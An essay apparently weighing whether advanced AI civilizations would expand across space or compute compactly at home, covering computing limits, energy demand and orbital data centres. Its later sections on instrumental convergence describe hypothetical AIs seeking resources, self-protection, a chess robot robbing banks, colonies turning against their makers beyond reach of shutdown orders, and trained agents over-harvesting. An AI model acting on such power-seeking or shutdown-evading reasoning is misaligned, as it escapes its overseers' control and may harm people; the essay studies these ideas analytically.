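If the technology works, energy is not a serious obstacle. A Sun-like star gives off about 10^44 joules over its lifetime. Even the most energy-intensive case, with 500-tonne replicators and fusion rockets, would use about 10^38 joules of sunlight, so capturing the light of one more star would yield almost a million times the energy used for the whole launch. This weakens the premise that expansion consumes more than it adds, at least where no rival is competing for the same stars. But that energy might never reach the home system, so the gain matters only to a civilization that values what its colonies do.

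### Ceilings on all future computing

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated how much computing a civilization could do if it collected all the energy within reach in one place.

1. Self-copying machines spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they find into radiation and beam it home.
2. The radiation has to get home before the expansion cuts it off. The machines can therefore work only halfway to the horizon, which gives them an eighth of the volume inside it.
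3. The expansion stretches the radiation on its way home, leaving about an eighth of its energy on average.

About 1/64 of the energy in matter within the horizon, or 3.5 × 10^67 joules, therefore arrives. At the de Sitter temperature, the lowest temperature the sky will reach, this is enough to process 1.35 × 10^120 bits. Computing power that doubled every 18 months would hit this ceiling within about 600 years. The calculation counts dark matter as fuel. With ordinary matter alone, the ceiling would be about one-sixth as high.

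The distant machines could instead compute on the spot and send back only their results. They would avoid losing energy on the way home but have less time to work, and the total would be about a sixth as large. If dark energy grew stronger with time, the sky would eventually warm up, and computing early in many places could be better by a factor of up to 10^10.

Gurses derives a higher ceiling from entropy. The region inside one horizon can absorb about 3 × 10^122 k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Each irreversible operation adds at least k ln 2, so the total possible is about 5 × 10^122 operations. This is 370 times the ceiling for energy collected in one place, because it doesn't account for the difficulty of gathering the energy. The entropy ceiling applies only to irreversible operations, but Gurses also gives a limit of 2.3 × 10^103 per second for operations of any kind.

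Both ceilings apply to a single connected region. Colonies that lose contact with one another end up inside separate horizons, each with its own limit. If colonies used all the matter the 99% probes could reach, without moving it, and computed at the de Sitter temperature, they could perform about 8 × 10^121 erasures in total. That is 60 times what Krauss and Starkman allow for a civilization that brings its energy home. Actual totals would be far lower, since no known machine could work at such a low temperature.

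### Comparing the gains

Ćirković and Radujkov combine the main quantities in one formula. The number of bits a civilization can process is

I = qMc² / (kT ln 2),

where M is the mass it controls, q is the fraction of that mass it turns into usable energy, and T is the temperature at which it releases heat. Real machines need more energy than the Landauer limit, which divides the result by a further factor.

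The table puts the possible gains side by side.

| Change | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Replacing 2023 logic gates with gates at the Landauer limit, at 300 K | 226,000 |
| Releasing heat at 2.725 K instead of 300 K | 110 |
| Using black holes instead of fusion for energy | 45 |
| Computing reversibly with one error per trillion steps | 25 billion |
| Expanding from one star to all the stars in the Milky Way | 250 billion |
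| Expanding from a supercluster to everything within reach at 99% of light speed | 70,000 |
| Expanding from one Sun-like star to all the stars within reach at 99% of light speed | 9 × 10^19 |

Waiting for a colder sky could add a factor of 270 million at realistic temperatures, or 10^30 at the extreme.

Reversible computing can rival the gain from taking over a galaxy, while cooling alone adds little by comparison. Gurses's index of technological capability gives a similar result for irreversible logic. The index counts a tenfold gain in power the same as a tenfold gain in efficiency, and a factor of ten billion in either adds one point. Bringing today's gates to the Landauer limit at the temperature of the sky would add 0.78 points, compared with one point for going from the power of a star to that of a galaxy.

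A civilization can combine these gains, and they multiply. The next table shows how many operations it could perform if it turned 0.7% of its stars' mass into energy, as hydrogen fusion does.

| | One Sun-like star | All the stars within reach at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 gates at 300 K | 1.9 × 10^60 | 1.8 × 10^80 |
| Gates at the Landauer limit at 2.725 K | 4.8 × 10^67 | 4.5 × 10^87 |

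Replacing 2023 gates with ideal ones would multiply a civilization's total operations by 25 million, whether it has one star or all of them. The gain from expanding would grow by the same factor, from 1.8 × 10^80 operations to 4.5 × 10^87.

The energy used for expansion doesn't cancel this advantage. As a civilization becomes more efficient, the computing it gives up for each joule spent launching probes rises by the same factor as the computing it gets from each joule the probes find. Expansion is therefore as good an investment as before. A more efficient civilization can do without more matter only if it needs a limited amount of computing.

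### When the gains do not multiply

The gains don't simply multiply when they require the same material. Cold machines need large radiators, and reversible machines need more hardware because they run slowly. A civilization might not have enough solid matter at home for both the radiators and the extra hardware. In that case, expansion would provide material for more efficient machines as well as more energy.

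Distance is a bigger problem for a civilization that needs its results in one place. Gurses points out that a civilization using a galaxy's power at 3 K would need a radiator that light takes about 50,000 years to cross, so most of its operations would be nearly independent of one another. The restrictions are tighter between galaxies, where Ord calculates that a probe can report back only from within half the radius of the reachable universe. That region has about 2 billion galaxies, and results from even the nearest groups have to be sent within about 150 billion years.

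By then the sky will be about 6,000 times colder than today, and 500 billion years from now it will be roughly a billion times colder still. If the energy needed for each operation keeps falling with the temperature, one galaxy computing at that later time could do about as much as a billion galaxies that had to finish early. For this goal, the gains from expansion and waiting don't multiply, because the distant galaxies can't wait for the colder sky.

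This comparison depends on how cold a machine can usefully run. If errors stop further improvement at about 10^-8 K, as *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests, waiting beyond the 150-billion-year deadline multiplies the computation each galaxy can do by only about 45,000. A cluster of 1,000 galaxies could then do as much as about 45 million galaxies that finished at the deadline. A network of 2 billion galaxies might still do more than the cluster, although its most distant members would have to send their results much earlier, when the sky was warmer.

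A civilization could also bring distant matter home instead of computing where the matter is and sending back the results. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) proposes surrounding stars with Dyson spheres and using the stars' own light to push them towards the centre of the civilization. This would work best for stars with 0.2 to 1 times the Sun's mass. It could gather them from as far away as several tens of megaparsecs and increase the available energy several thousandfold.

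*That is not dead which can eternal lie* gives a similar figure for rockets that turn mass into energy with perfect efficiency. A civilization could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its home supercluster, but would use up more than 90% of the reachable mass on the way. If dark matter and thin gas couldn't power the journey, the mass delivered would fall by another factor of about 100.

*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) objects that no known technology can move stars, that Sun-like stars burn out in about ten billion years, and that smaller stars are too faint to make the journey in time. It suggests that civilizations would instead move to rich clusters of galaxies, where gravity already holds the most matter together. The Virgo cluster, about 50 million light-years away, has around 1,000 galaxies. A civilization that wanted the most computing in one connected place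 would have good reason to leave home, even if it never tried to fill the reachable universe.

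## Whether greater efficiency reduces the demand for resources

A civilization with more efficient computers can do the same work with less energy and matter, or more work with the same amount. The argument for compression depends on the civilization eventually being content with less, so that efficiency gains at home remove the need for more matter. Humanity, the only civilization whose use of computers anyone can observe, has so far used better computers to do vastly more work, and its energy use for computing has also risen.

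### The Jevons effect

In 1865 the economist William Jevons observed that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. A better engine needed less coal for each task, but it also made factory goods and transport cheaper, so people bought more of them. Economists call this extra demand a rebound. When the rebound is large enough to raise total use of the resource, they call it the Jevons effect, or Jevons' paradox.

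Whether total use rises depends on the *price elasticity* of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1%. Suppose energy is the only cost of computing and engineers cut the energy per operation to a fraction f of what it was. The price falls to the same fraction of its old level. If the elasticity has a constant value ε, people buy f^(−ε) times as much computing, and their total energy use changes by a factor of f^(1−ε), which is an increase only if ε is greater than 1. The table shows what happens when the energy per operation halves.

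| Price elasticity | Computing bought | Total energy used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 29% less |
| 1 | 2 times as much | The same |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | 41% more |

The condition is much stricter if energy is a small part of the price. If electricity accounts for a tenth of the price, halving the electricity needed for each task makes computing only 5% cheaper. Total energy use then rises only if that 5% price cut more than doubles demand, which would take an elasticity above 13. In practice, better chips and software usually also reduce the hardware needed for each task, so the price falls by more than the saving on electricity.

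Even eliminating waste can increase energy use. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, Hull and Sattath (2026) analysed a proposal for Bitcoin-style currencies, whose "miners" spend electricity on calculations that do nothing except secure the currency. Under the proposal, miners would do calculations that customers want. In one example, customers spend a dollar on useful computing for every 25 cents that miners spend on wasted computing, and the elasticity of demand is 3 at the starting price. When the miners switch to useful work, their 25 cents subsidises the customers' computing. The price falls by a sixth, customers use 50% more computing, and total electricity use rises by 20%.

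Economists have estimated the elasticity for cloud computing, in which customers rent time on a company's machines. Hull and Sattath cite a figure of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. More recent estimates are lower. One study found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, and another found about 0.5. At these lower values, greater efficiency would reduce energy use. But the studies measure how customers respond to the price of one service, and they probably miss uses that people invent only after computing has been cheap for years.

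### The record since 1950

Since 1950, the energy used per logic operation has fallen by a factor of 10^11.7, while the world's total energy use has risen only sixfold. Gurses calculates how many operations humanity could perform if it used all its energy for computing, and attributes 94–95% of the growth in that number, measured in powers of ten, to efficiency. This supports one part of the argument for compression, since better machines have contributed far more to that growth than extra energy has.

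Yet the energy used for computing has also grown enormously. ENIAC, a pioneering electronic computer of the 1940s, drew 150 kilowatts. A machine as efficient as the El Capitan supercomputer would need about 40 billionths of a watt to do the same additions. Data centres nevertheless drew an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, as much as 370,000 ENIACs. They used about 485 terawatt-hours that year, and in November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that this would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, growing by about 15% a year.

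Efficiency has sometimes nearly kept up with demand. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports a period in which data centres' workload rose by 340% but their energy use rose by only 20–70%. If lower energy costs had caused all of this growth, the elasticity of demand would have been between about 1.1 and 1.6. The true effect was probably smaller, because demand would have risen somewhat anyway. The paper also reports that the energy used for cryptocurrency mining rose from 4 terawatt-hours to between 100 and 150, which shows how a new use can offset savings elsewhere.

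AI costs have fallen much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark was falling about 13-fold a year. But users also buy better performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running the most advanced models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Spending by AI companies has risen too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

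Google and Meta report that efficiency gains have not reduced their total energy use. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google writes that the company cut the energy used per query to its Gemini model 33-fold in one year, but that the use of AI grew even faster. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a similar report from Meta, which found that efficiency gains encouraged new uses of AI and that its electricity demand kept rising.

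This does not prove that efficiency caused the whole increase. AI models also became able to do things that no earlier model could do at any price, and investors paid for data centres in the hope of future profits. Measuring the Jevons effect exactly would require knowing how much energy people would have used for computing if computers had stopped improving. For most present uses, they would probably have used very little, since almost nobody could have afforded them at 1950 prices.

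### Data centres in orbit

Demand for computing has also led companies to look for energy beyond Earth. The Google team proposes Project Suncatcher, in which solar-powered satellites would carry the company's AI chips. The Sun emits more than 100 trillion times the power of humanity's total electricity production. In the right orbit, a solar panel is almost always in sunlight and can receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as a panel at middle latitudes on the ground.

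The plan would collect more sunlight by adding clusters of satellites, while keeping the chips within each cluster near one another. The team describes a cluster of 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 kilometres, all within a kilometre of the cluster's centre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. The satellites have to fly close together because the laser beams that link them spread out with distance, and the links need strong signals to carry as much data as the cables in a data centre.

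The team tested a chip in a proton beam to simulate radiation in orbit. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at nearly three times the dose expected over a five-year mission. Radiation also caused silent errors, which the team estimates would affect about one in three million answers in orbit. That error rate is probably acceptable for answering queries, but the effect on training new models needs more study.

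Cost is a harder problem. If launch prices fall to $200 per kilogram, which the team thinks could happen by about 2035, launching enough satellites to supply one kilowatt would cost $810 to $7,500 a year over their service life. US data centres on the ground pay $570 to $3,000 a year for the same power. The launch figures exclude the cost of building the satellites, and the price forecast requires about 180 SpaceX Starship launches a year.

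Google launched a prototype satellite the size of a refrigerator on October 1, 2026. According to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), its four chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat, and the radiators are among its heaviest parts. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the link between them. Travis Beals, who leads the project, doesn't expect computing to be cheaper in orbit than on the ground within five years.

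SpaceX has a far larger plan, called Starmind. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorized the company to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, with the first due by 2033 (Aviation Week, 2026, *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX said in its application that a main motive was progress towards a Kardashev Type II civilization, one that uses the power of a whole star (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*).

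Garrett suggests that such projects may be the start of the outward migration that cold computing would encourage, but so far they are weak evidence for it. The satellites would stay within about a thousand kilometres of the ground, in full sunlight, and would run much warmer than the computers Garrett has in mind. Companies are also trying to escape problems that have little to do with physics, such as public opposition to data centres. Still, the plans show that a civilization can begin to expand for the sake of computing while its chips are hundreds of thousands of times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows.

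### Reasons growth might stop

People don't want unlimited amounts of everything. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, points out that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, and infers that a civilization with a stable population may have no strong reason to move much further up the Kardashev scale. Corbet also expects technology to level off. Research papers and patents may be getting less disruptive, and future discoveries in physics may have few practical uses. Learning what dark matter is made of, for example, might not lead to any new technology.

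The American figures show that energy demand can level off in a rich society. They are less informative about AI, because the number of copies of a program can grow as fast as its owners can build hardware. Total demand would then rise even if each copy needed no more energy than before.

World energy use hasn't levelled off. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) compares 60 years of data with Kardashev's assumption that a civilization's energy use grows by 1% a year. That rate is too slow to fit the data, but steady growth of 2.01% a year fits as well as a straight line does. The results therefore don't support the "statistical falsification" of exponential growth claimed in the paper's subtitle.

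Exponential growth at 2.01% would reach the Sun's output in about 3550, while linear growth would take 1.6 × 10^15 years, long after the Sun had died. Gurovich concludes that civilizations are unlikely to build Dyson spheres, because linear growth is too slow and exponential growth would overheat the planet first. But 60 years of data can't show which trend will continue, or whether either will. Gurovich acknowledges that the data cover only one civilization and that growth could speed up if that civilization expanded into space.

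The overheating problem is real. Apart from energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, such as sunlight, nearly all the energy people use there adds heat that the planet must radiate away. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when this would raise the surface to 100 °C:

1. The Earth now absorbs about 6,000 times as much power from sunlight as humanity uses.
2. To stay in balance at 100 °C, it would have to radiate between four and five times as much as it does now.
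3. Human energy use would therefore have to grow about 22,000-fold, which takes 1,000 years at 1% a year or 67 years at 15%.

The calculation ignores the greenhouse effect, and including it would make the date slightly earlier. Life would become impossible well before water boiled. The 15% rate is the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity demand, which is growing far faster than total energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of the world's electricity at only 1.5% in 2024. They also list factors that could slow AI's growth, including high electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of new training text. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from a move into space.

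More efficient computers would delay this waste-heat limit only if total energy use grew more slowly as a result. The limit applies only to activity on the planet. A computer in orbit can radiate its heat into space, and an AI doesn't need a planet with liquid water. Waste heat is therefore a reason for a civilization that keeps wanting more energy to move its computers off the planet.

Expansion can't sustain exponential growth forever either. Nachtrieb and Smith imagine a civilization that spreads in all directions and uses every star it reaches. If it spreads at the speed of light, the sphere it occupies, of radius R, grows in volume by a fraction 3c/R each year. At a radius of 300 light-years, that is 1% a year, and the rate falls as the sphere grows. Exponential growth at 1% would therefore have to end there, although the civilization could still gain more energy every year by continuing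 to spread.

### From human markets to a mature AI

For decades, machines have followed the trend towards density that Smart describes, while their number and the energy they use have grown rapidly. This record is evidence against inferring that a civilization will need fewer resources because its machines keep getting smaller and more efficient. Anyone who argues that gains at home make more matter unnecessary needs a separate reason to think that demand for computing will stop growing.

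But the record covers about 75 years of rapid improvement in efficiency, and a mature AI might have little left to improve. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) points out that once hardware approaches its physical limits, energy use follows the demand for computing more directly. The Jevons effect would then end, because computing would no longer be getting cheaper.

The elasticities that economists measure also reflect the budgets and tastes of customers in a market, whereas an AI that controlled a whole star might not buy computing from anyone. If each operation took half the energy, an AI that wanted to finish one fixed calculation would use half as much energy, while one that wanted as much computing as possible would do twice as much and still use all the star's light. Data on cloud customers can't show which of these an AI would resemble.

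## Whether an advanced AI would want more than it has

How much computing an advanced AI would do depends on its goals as well as on the resources that physics requires for each computation. The argument for compression assumes that such an AI would mainly want computing, and that the drawbacks of expansion would outweigh the benefits. Neither assumption follows from physics. An AI that wanted to cover planets with statues would need more stone no matter how good its computers were, while one that valued wilderness might leave other stars alone even if reaching them took no resources.

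In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković defend computing as a rough measure of what almost any civilization could achieve. They count even actions valued for their own sake as information processing, because those actions change the state of the world. The measure works poorly for goals such as making statues, because stone would run out long before computing capacity did.

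### Why most goals seem to need resources

In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would develop drives to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. An AI with the last two drives would expand while making its machines more compact or efficient.

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play good chess. It would play better with more computing power and with money for books and tutors, so it might break into computers or rob banks. It would also prefer to get resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep them from others.

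In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general version of this argument, now called *instrumental convergence*. Some things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's example of an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. In many situations, that AI would have a reason to acquire unlimited matter.

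Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. An agent acts in a universe of separate regions, and doesn't care what happens in one of them. Every best plan includes taking resources from that region if two conditions hold:

1. The agent gets back at least as many resources there as it spends.
2. The extra resources let it do better elsewhere than it could without them.

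An AI that cares about a region of space may still exploit it. If it valued an untouched planetary system at 5 units and the system's materials at 8 units for use elsewhere, it would mine the system.

The argument for compression works only if the drawbacks of expansion outweigh its benefits, or if the gains available at home make more matter unnecessary. The energy needed for expansion is unlikely to outweigh the benefits by itself, because the light of one extra star would supply far more energy than the launch used. But the model leaves out delay, and it assumes that the agent is a single decision-maker that never loses control of what it sends out.

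### What the critics dispute

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money, for example, is useful to nearly everyone, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI with ordinary scruples might still expand into space, however, because mining a lifeless planet need not hurt anyone.

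Gallow examines what an AI would do if its desires were chosen at random. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. When it faces more options or a series of choices, it can be biased toward keeping its present desires, leaving less to chance, and choosing acts that give it more choices later. For example, suppose it can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose from nine others. The chance that it likes today's prize best is one in ten, so it will probably wait.

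Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. Sending out probes could give an AI more choices later, but could also make the results of its plan harder to predict. In a discussion with readers, Gallow said that the bias towards having more choices and the bias towards predictable results compete in plans to seek power, and had no idea which would be stronger in a given case.

The result for single choices is weak evidence against instrumental convergence, because resources are useful mainly for later choices. In Gallow's model, an AI's random desires can also concern the act itself. The AI is as likely to dislike the act of launching probes as to like it, which hides any advantage the probes would bring.

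*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the convergence claim. In its model, an agent gains power when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. If one option allows everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the option that allows more. If that option improves the agent's prospects whatever the agent's goals are, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small risk to get it.

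Most real options close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can always predict which of these options an agent will choose. An "easy to please" agent, which finds most outcomes nearly ideal, mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while a "hard to please" agent mainly wants to make the few excellent outcomes more likely. Tarsney expects the convergence claim to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and least predictive for agents surrounded by others of similar strength. An AI alone in a galaxy of unclaimed matter might have that chance, although signal delay would prevent it from controlling distant matter closely.

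### How value grows with resources

Random goals are less informative than specific ones. Suppose an AI has a Sun-like star, enough for 4.8 × 10^67 operations on ideal irreversible machines, and the rest of the Milky Way could give it 250 billion times as much. The table compares three goals:

- A *linear* goal gains the same value from each added unit of resources. An example is creating as many happy lives as possible.
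- A goal with *diminishing* returns gains less from each added unit. An example is making discoveries that each take ten times as much computing as the one before.
- A *capped* goal stops gaining once it is complete. An example is finishing one calculation of 10^60 operations.

The last column imagines a gamble in which the AI wins the whole galaxy or loses its star and everything else.

| Goal | Value with one star | Value with the Milky Way | Chance of winning needed to accept the gamble |
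|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 250 billion | 4 in a trillion |
| Diminishing | 67 discoveries | 79 discoveries | 85% |
| Capped | 1 finished calculation | 1 finished calculation | Never worth accepting |

Sending probes wouldn't usually mean risking the home star, but the gamble shows how much danger each AI would tolerate. Diminishing returns make the AI cautious, but it would still want the other 12 discoveries if it could get them safely and with few resources.

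A goal can also be tied to one place. An AI that cared only about the Earth would value distant matter as material to bring home or as a base from which to defend the planet. Distance matters even more if a goal is urgent. The nearest star system is 4.2 light-years away, so an AI that needed the answer to a new question within eight years could not get help from machines there, even if they were already in place.

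An AI with several goals could act like one with only a linear goal, even if that goal had little weight, because it would have no better use for spare resources once the other goals were complete. Sandberg and colleagues add that a civilization may be unsure which values are right. Since it might be unable to change its plans after launch, it could gather enough resources at the start to serve several possible values.

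### Insurance for a limited goal

Doing 10^60 operations needs only one part in 48 million of what the star could provide. An AI with this goal would seem to have no reason to leave home, unless something might destroy its home before it finished.

Suppose the chance of such a disaster is one in a million. If the AI sends a copy of its work to another star, and the copy has a 50% chance of surviving and finishing the calculation, the chance of failure falls to one in two million. The AI has so much spare capacity that it can do this without giving up anything it wants.

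If backups fail independently, each additional one halves the remaining risk, so the AI always has some reason to add another as long as they are harmless. But suppose each one also has a one-in-a-billion chance of malfunctioning and ruining the whole project. The ninth backup removes a risk of about two in a billion, so it is worth adding. The tenth removes slightly less than one in a billion, so the AI should stop at nine.

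These numbers are invented, but they show that a capped goal doesn't guarantee a limited reach. In this example, the danger created by the AI's own backups limits its reach. Defending against attack could require far more matter than backups, because the AI would need enough to resist the strongest enemy it expected.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more likely, then even sending a ninth backup of a calculation promotes the goal of completing it. But an AI that ignores improvements below some threshold might not send any backups.

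### Delay and control

An AI might stay in its own star system because it values the near future more than the distant future. Suppose a linear AI sends out probes at a tenth of the speed of light and values every star as much as its own.

1. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun, so after t years its colonies hold about 1.7 × 10^-5 × t³ stars.
2. The AI reduces the value of anything it receives later by a fraction r for each year of delay.
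3. Adding up the discounted value of the colonies over all future time gives about 10^-4/r³ times the value of the home star.

The colonies are worth about 100 home stars at a discount rate of 1% a year, about 0.8 at 5%, and about 0.1 at 10%. Discounting therefore stops expansion only if the rate is high or expansion takes a lot of resources. Sandberg and colleagues expect the civilizations that expand to discount little, since those that discount steeply may never begin projects that take thousands of years.

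Controlling a distant colony is a harder problem. If a colony 100 light-years away turned against its makers, they would learn of it 100 years later, and an order to shut down would take another 100 years to arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that self-copying machines could take apart a small planet in a few decades, so the colony would have plenty of time to build its own industry before the order arrived.

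An AI could give each colony an exact copy of its goals, but the colony might not keep them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, a colony's values could drift without any error in its reasoning. The bias towards keeping desires that Gallow describes makes drift less likely but doesn't rule it out. Omohundro expected copies of an AI to protect themselves, because each would be surer of its own commitment to their shared goal than of the others'.

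Sandberg and colleagues suggest that agreements made before launch could last even after colonies lose contact, especially if the colonies' design enforces them. The expansion of the universe will also eventually prevent colonies in other groups of galaxies from invading. Fear of future rivals is therefore a stronger reason to avoid settling nearby stars, whose colonies could always come back, than to avoid settling other groups of galaxies.

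Expansion may also expose an AI to attack. A captured probe could reveal where its makers are and how their software works. Gallow notes that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition, which an AI would have to count among the drawbacks of expanding.

### Rivals and unclaimed matter

A rival can also make it dangerous for an AI not to expand. If an AI with a capped goal left the surrounding stars alone, a linear AI could take them and return with far greater resources. The capped AI might claim stars it had no use for to keep its rival from taking them. Two AIs that each wanted only one star could end up dividing the galaxy if neither could verify the other's goal.

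Trade might not protect a small civilization. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a powerful agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by using force. A compact civilization would be safe if it could make an attacker use more resources to conquer its system than the system would provide, but leaving most of its planets and starlight unused would give the attacker more to gain.

The value of a head start depends on whether a civilization can defend what it takes, which Sandberg and colleagues treat as an open assumption. Early expansion could secure matter almost permanently if defenders have the advantage, and might leave nothing for latecomers to claim, but if attackers have the advantage, a civilization with a large territory might only have more to lose.

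An AI without rivals would have less reason to hurry. A linear AI could spend centuries improving its probes and gain more from the improvements than it lost in galaxies by waiting. An AI that wanted only to complete its calculation would not need the lost galaxies.

### Quiet expansion

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a strategy between staying home and taking everything. A civilization would send small robotic probes that spread thinly, use little power and spend most of their time dormant. They would preserve knowledge and biological information, observe planets with life without disturbing them, and provide backup computing.

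In one estimate, each probe weighs 10 kilograms and travels at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about as much as sunlight delivers in nine hours to one square kilometre at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would send one to each of roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. If each successful probe made two or three more from local material, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

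The estimate leaves out the fuel needed to slow down, and nobody knows how to build a 10-kilogram machine that can make more probes. But energy would hardly be a constraint even if the probes were much larger. If each weighed 500 tonnes, like the cautious design Armstrong and Sandberg considered, the Dyson swarm in the opening example would need less than a tenth of a millisecond to collect enough energy to bring all 10,000 up to speed.

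The paper treats such insurance as rational when pV > c. Here p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would end a civilization confined to one place, V is the value of its survival, and c is the cost of the probes, measured on the same scale as V. Since c is tiny, almost any risk seems to justify sending the probes.

This assumes that the probes remove the whole risk and create none. If they remove only a fraction f of it and add a new risk q, the condition becomes pfV > c + qV. When c is tiny, the condition depends mainly on whether the probes prevent more disasters than they cause. The paper accepts that uncontrolled copying would be dangerous, and proposes limits on copying, local inspections and a way to shut probes down. Limits built into the probes would be more reliable than orders from home, which could arrive a century too late.

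The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI would discourage expansion across the galaxy, because prestige and romance are the main motives for it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* replies that rational behavior depends on one's goals. An AI that saw no point in a galactic empire might still want backups of itself and its knowledge.

Quiet expansion suits an AI that has a capped goal and needs insurance. It suits an AI with a linear goal less well, because it leaves nearly all the matter unused. Such an AI might still start with small, quiet probes, then expand much further by mining the systems once its machines were better.

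### Where an AI's goals come from

Gallow and Tarsney use random goals to represent ignorance about what an AI would want, and neither claims that real AIs will have random goals. People build AI systems for particular purposes, and training shapes what the systems pursue. Gallow notes that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. Tarsney allows that future AIs might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power.

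However, training can go wrong. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to harvest trees in places where they were plentiful. In new surroundings, it kept cutting as fast as it could and destroyed the forest. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. In both cases, gathering a resource had come to matter more than what the resource was for. This kind of mistake could turn a limited goal into an unlimited one.

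Thorstad replies that these agents were very simple, and that systems with broader training understand human intentions much better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it controlled a star, but it shows that a model can recognize limits nobody has stated.

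An AI's makers could also try to limit its ambitions directly. In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that an agent could *satisfice*, accepting any plan that was good enough. An AI that needed only a 99.9% chance of finishing its calculation would already have that at home, without backups. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that building a second, more ambitious AI to do the job could also count as good enough.

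Limiting an AI's goal may therefore not be enough, and its makers might also have to restrict how it pursues that goal, for example by forbidding self-copying probes. They could also create an expansive AI by accident. A company that trained an AI to earn as much money as possible would have given it a goal with no cap, even if nobody there had thought about expanding to other stars.

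## What the empty sky can and cannot show

The last premise in the argument for compression is that nearly all advanced civilizations turn inward, which is why the sky looks empty. A good reason for one AI to stay home doesn't establish this, because a single civilization that chose differently could fill a galaxy. Astronomers can test the premise only in part, mainly by looking for the heat that large machines give off.

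### The uniformity problem

Suppose 1,000 civilizations have arisen in the Milky Way, and each independently had a 1% chance of expanding in a way we could see. The chance that none of them did is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. For that chance to reach 50%, each civilization's chance of expanding would have to be about 0.07%. With 100,000 civilizations, Corbet's rough guess for the galaxy, it would have to be about 7 in a million. The uniformity problem is that a reason for most civilizations to stay home isn't enough to explain why we see none expanding.

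Wright quotes a rule from Freeman Dyson that makes such unanimity hard to believe. Dyson thought that one technological society in a million might feel driven to try any project that physics allows, however big or crazy. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* estimates that 3 million galaxies contain about 300 quadrillion rocky planets. If one in a billion of those planets had produced a civilization, there would be 300 million civilizations, and by Dyson's rule we would expect about 300 of them to try to take over a galaxy.

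These calculations assume that whether one civilization expands is independent of whether others do. A cause that affected all of them would make silence much more likely. Suppose every civilization has the same chance of expanding, but we know only that this chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2%. The average is still 1%, but the probability that none of the 1,000 expands rises from 0.004% to 5%, because the shared chance might be very close to zero.

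Smart tries to supply a shared cause by comparing civilizations to identical twins. Corbet proposes a simpler one. If science eventually stops producing powerful new technology, it should stop for everyone, because physics is the same everywhere. Corbet accepts that self-copying probes may be the weakest point in this argument, since modest technology might be enough to build them. In response, Corbet suggests that civilizations fear what such probes could become and grow bored after meeting a few others at the same level, but fear and boredom are much less likely than physics to be universal.

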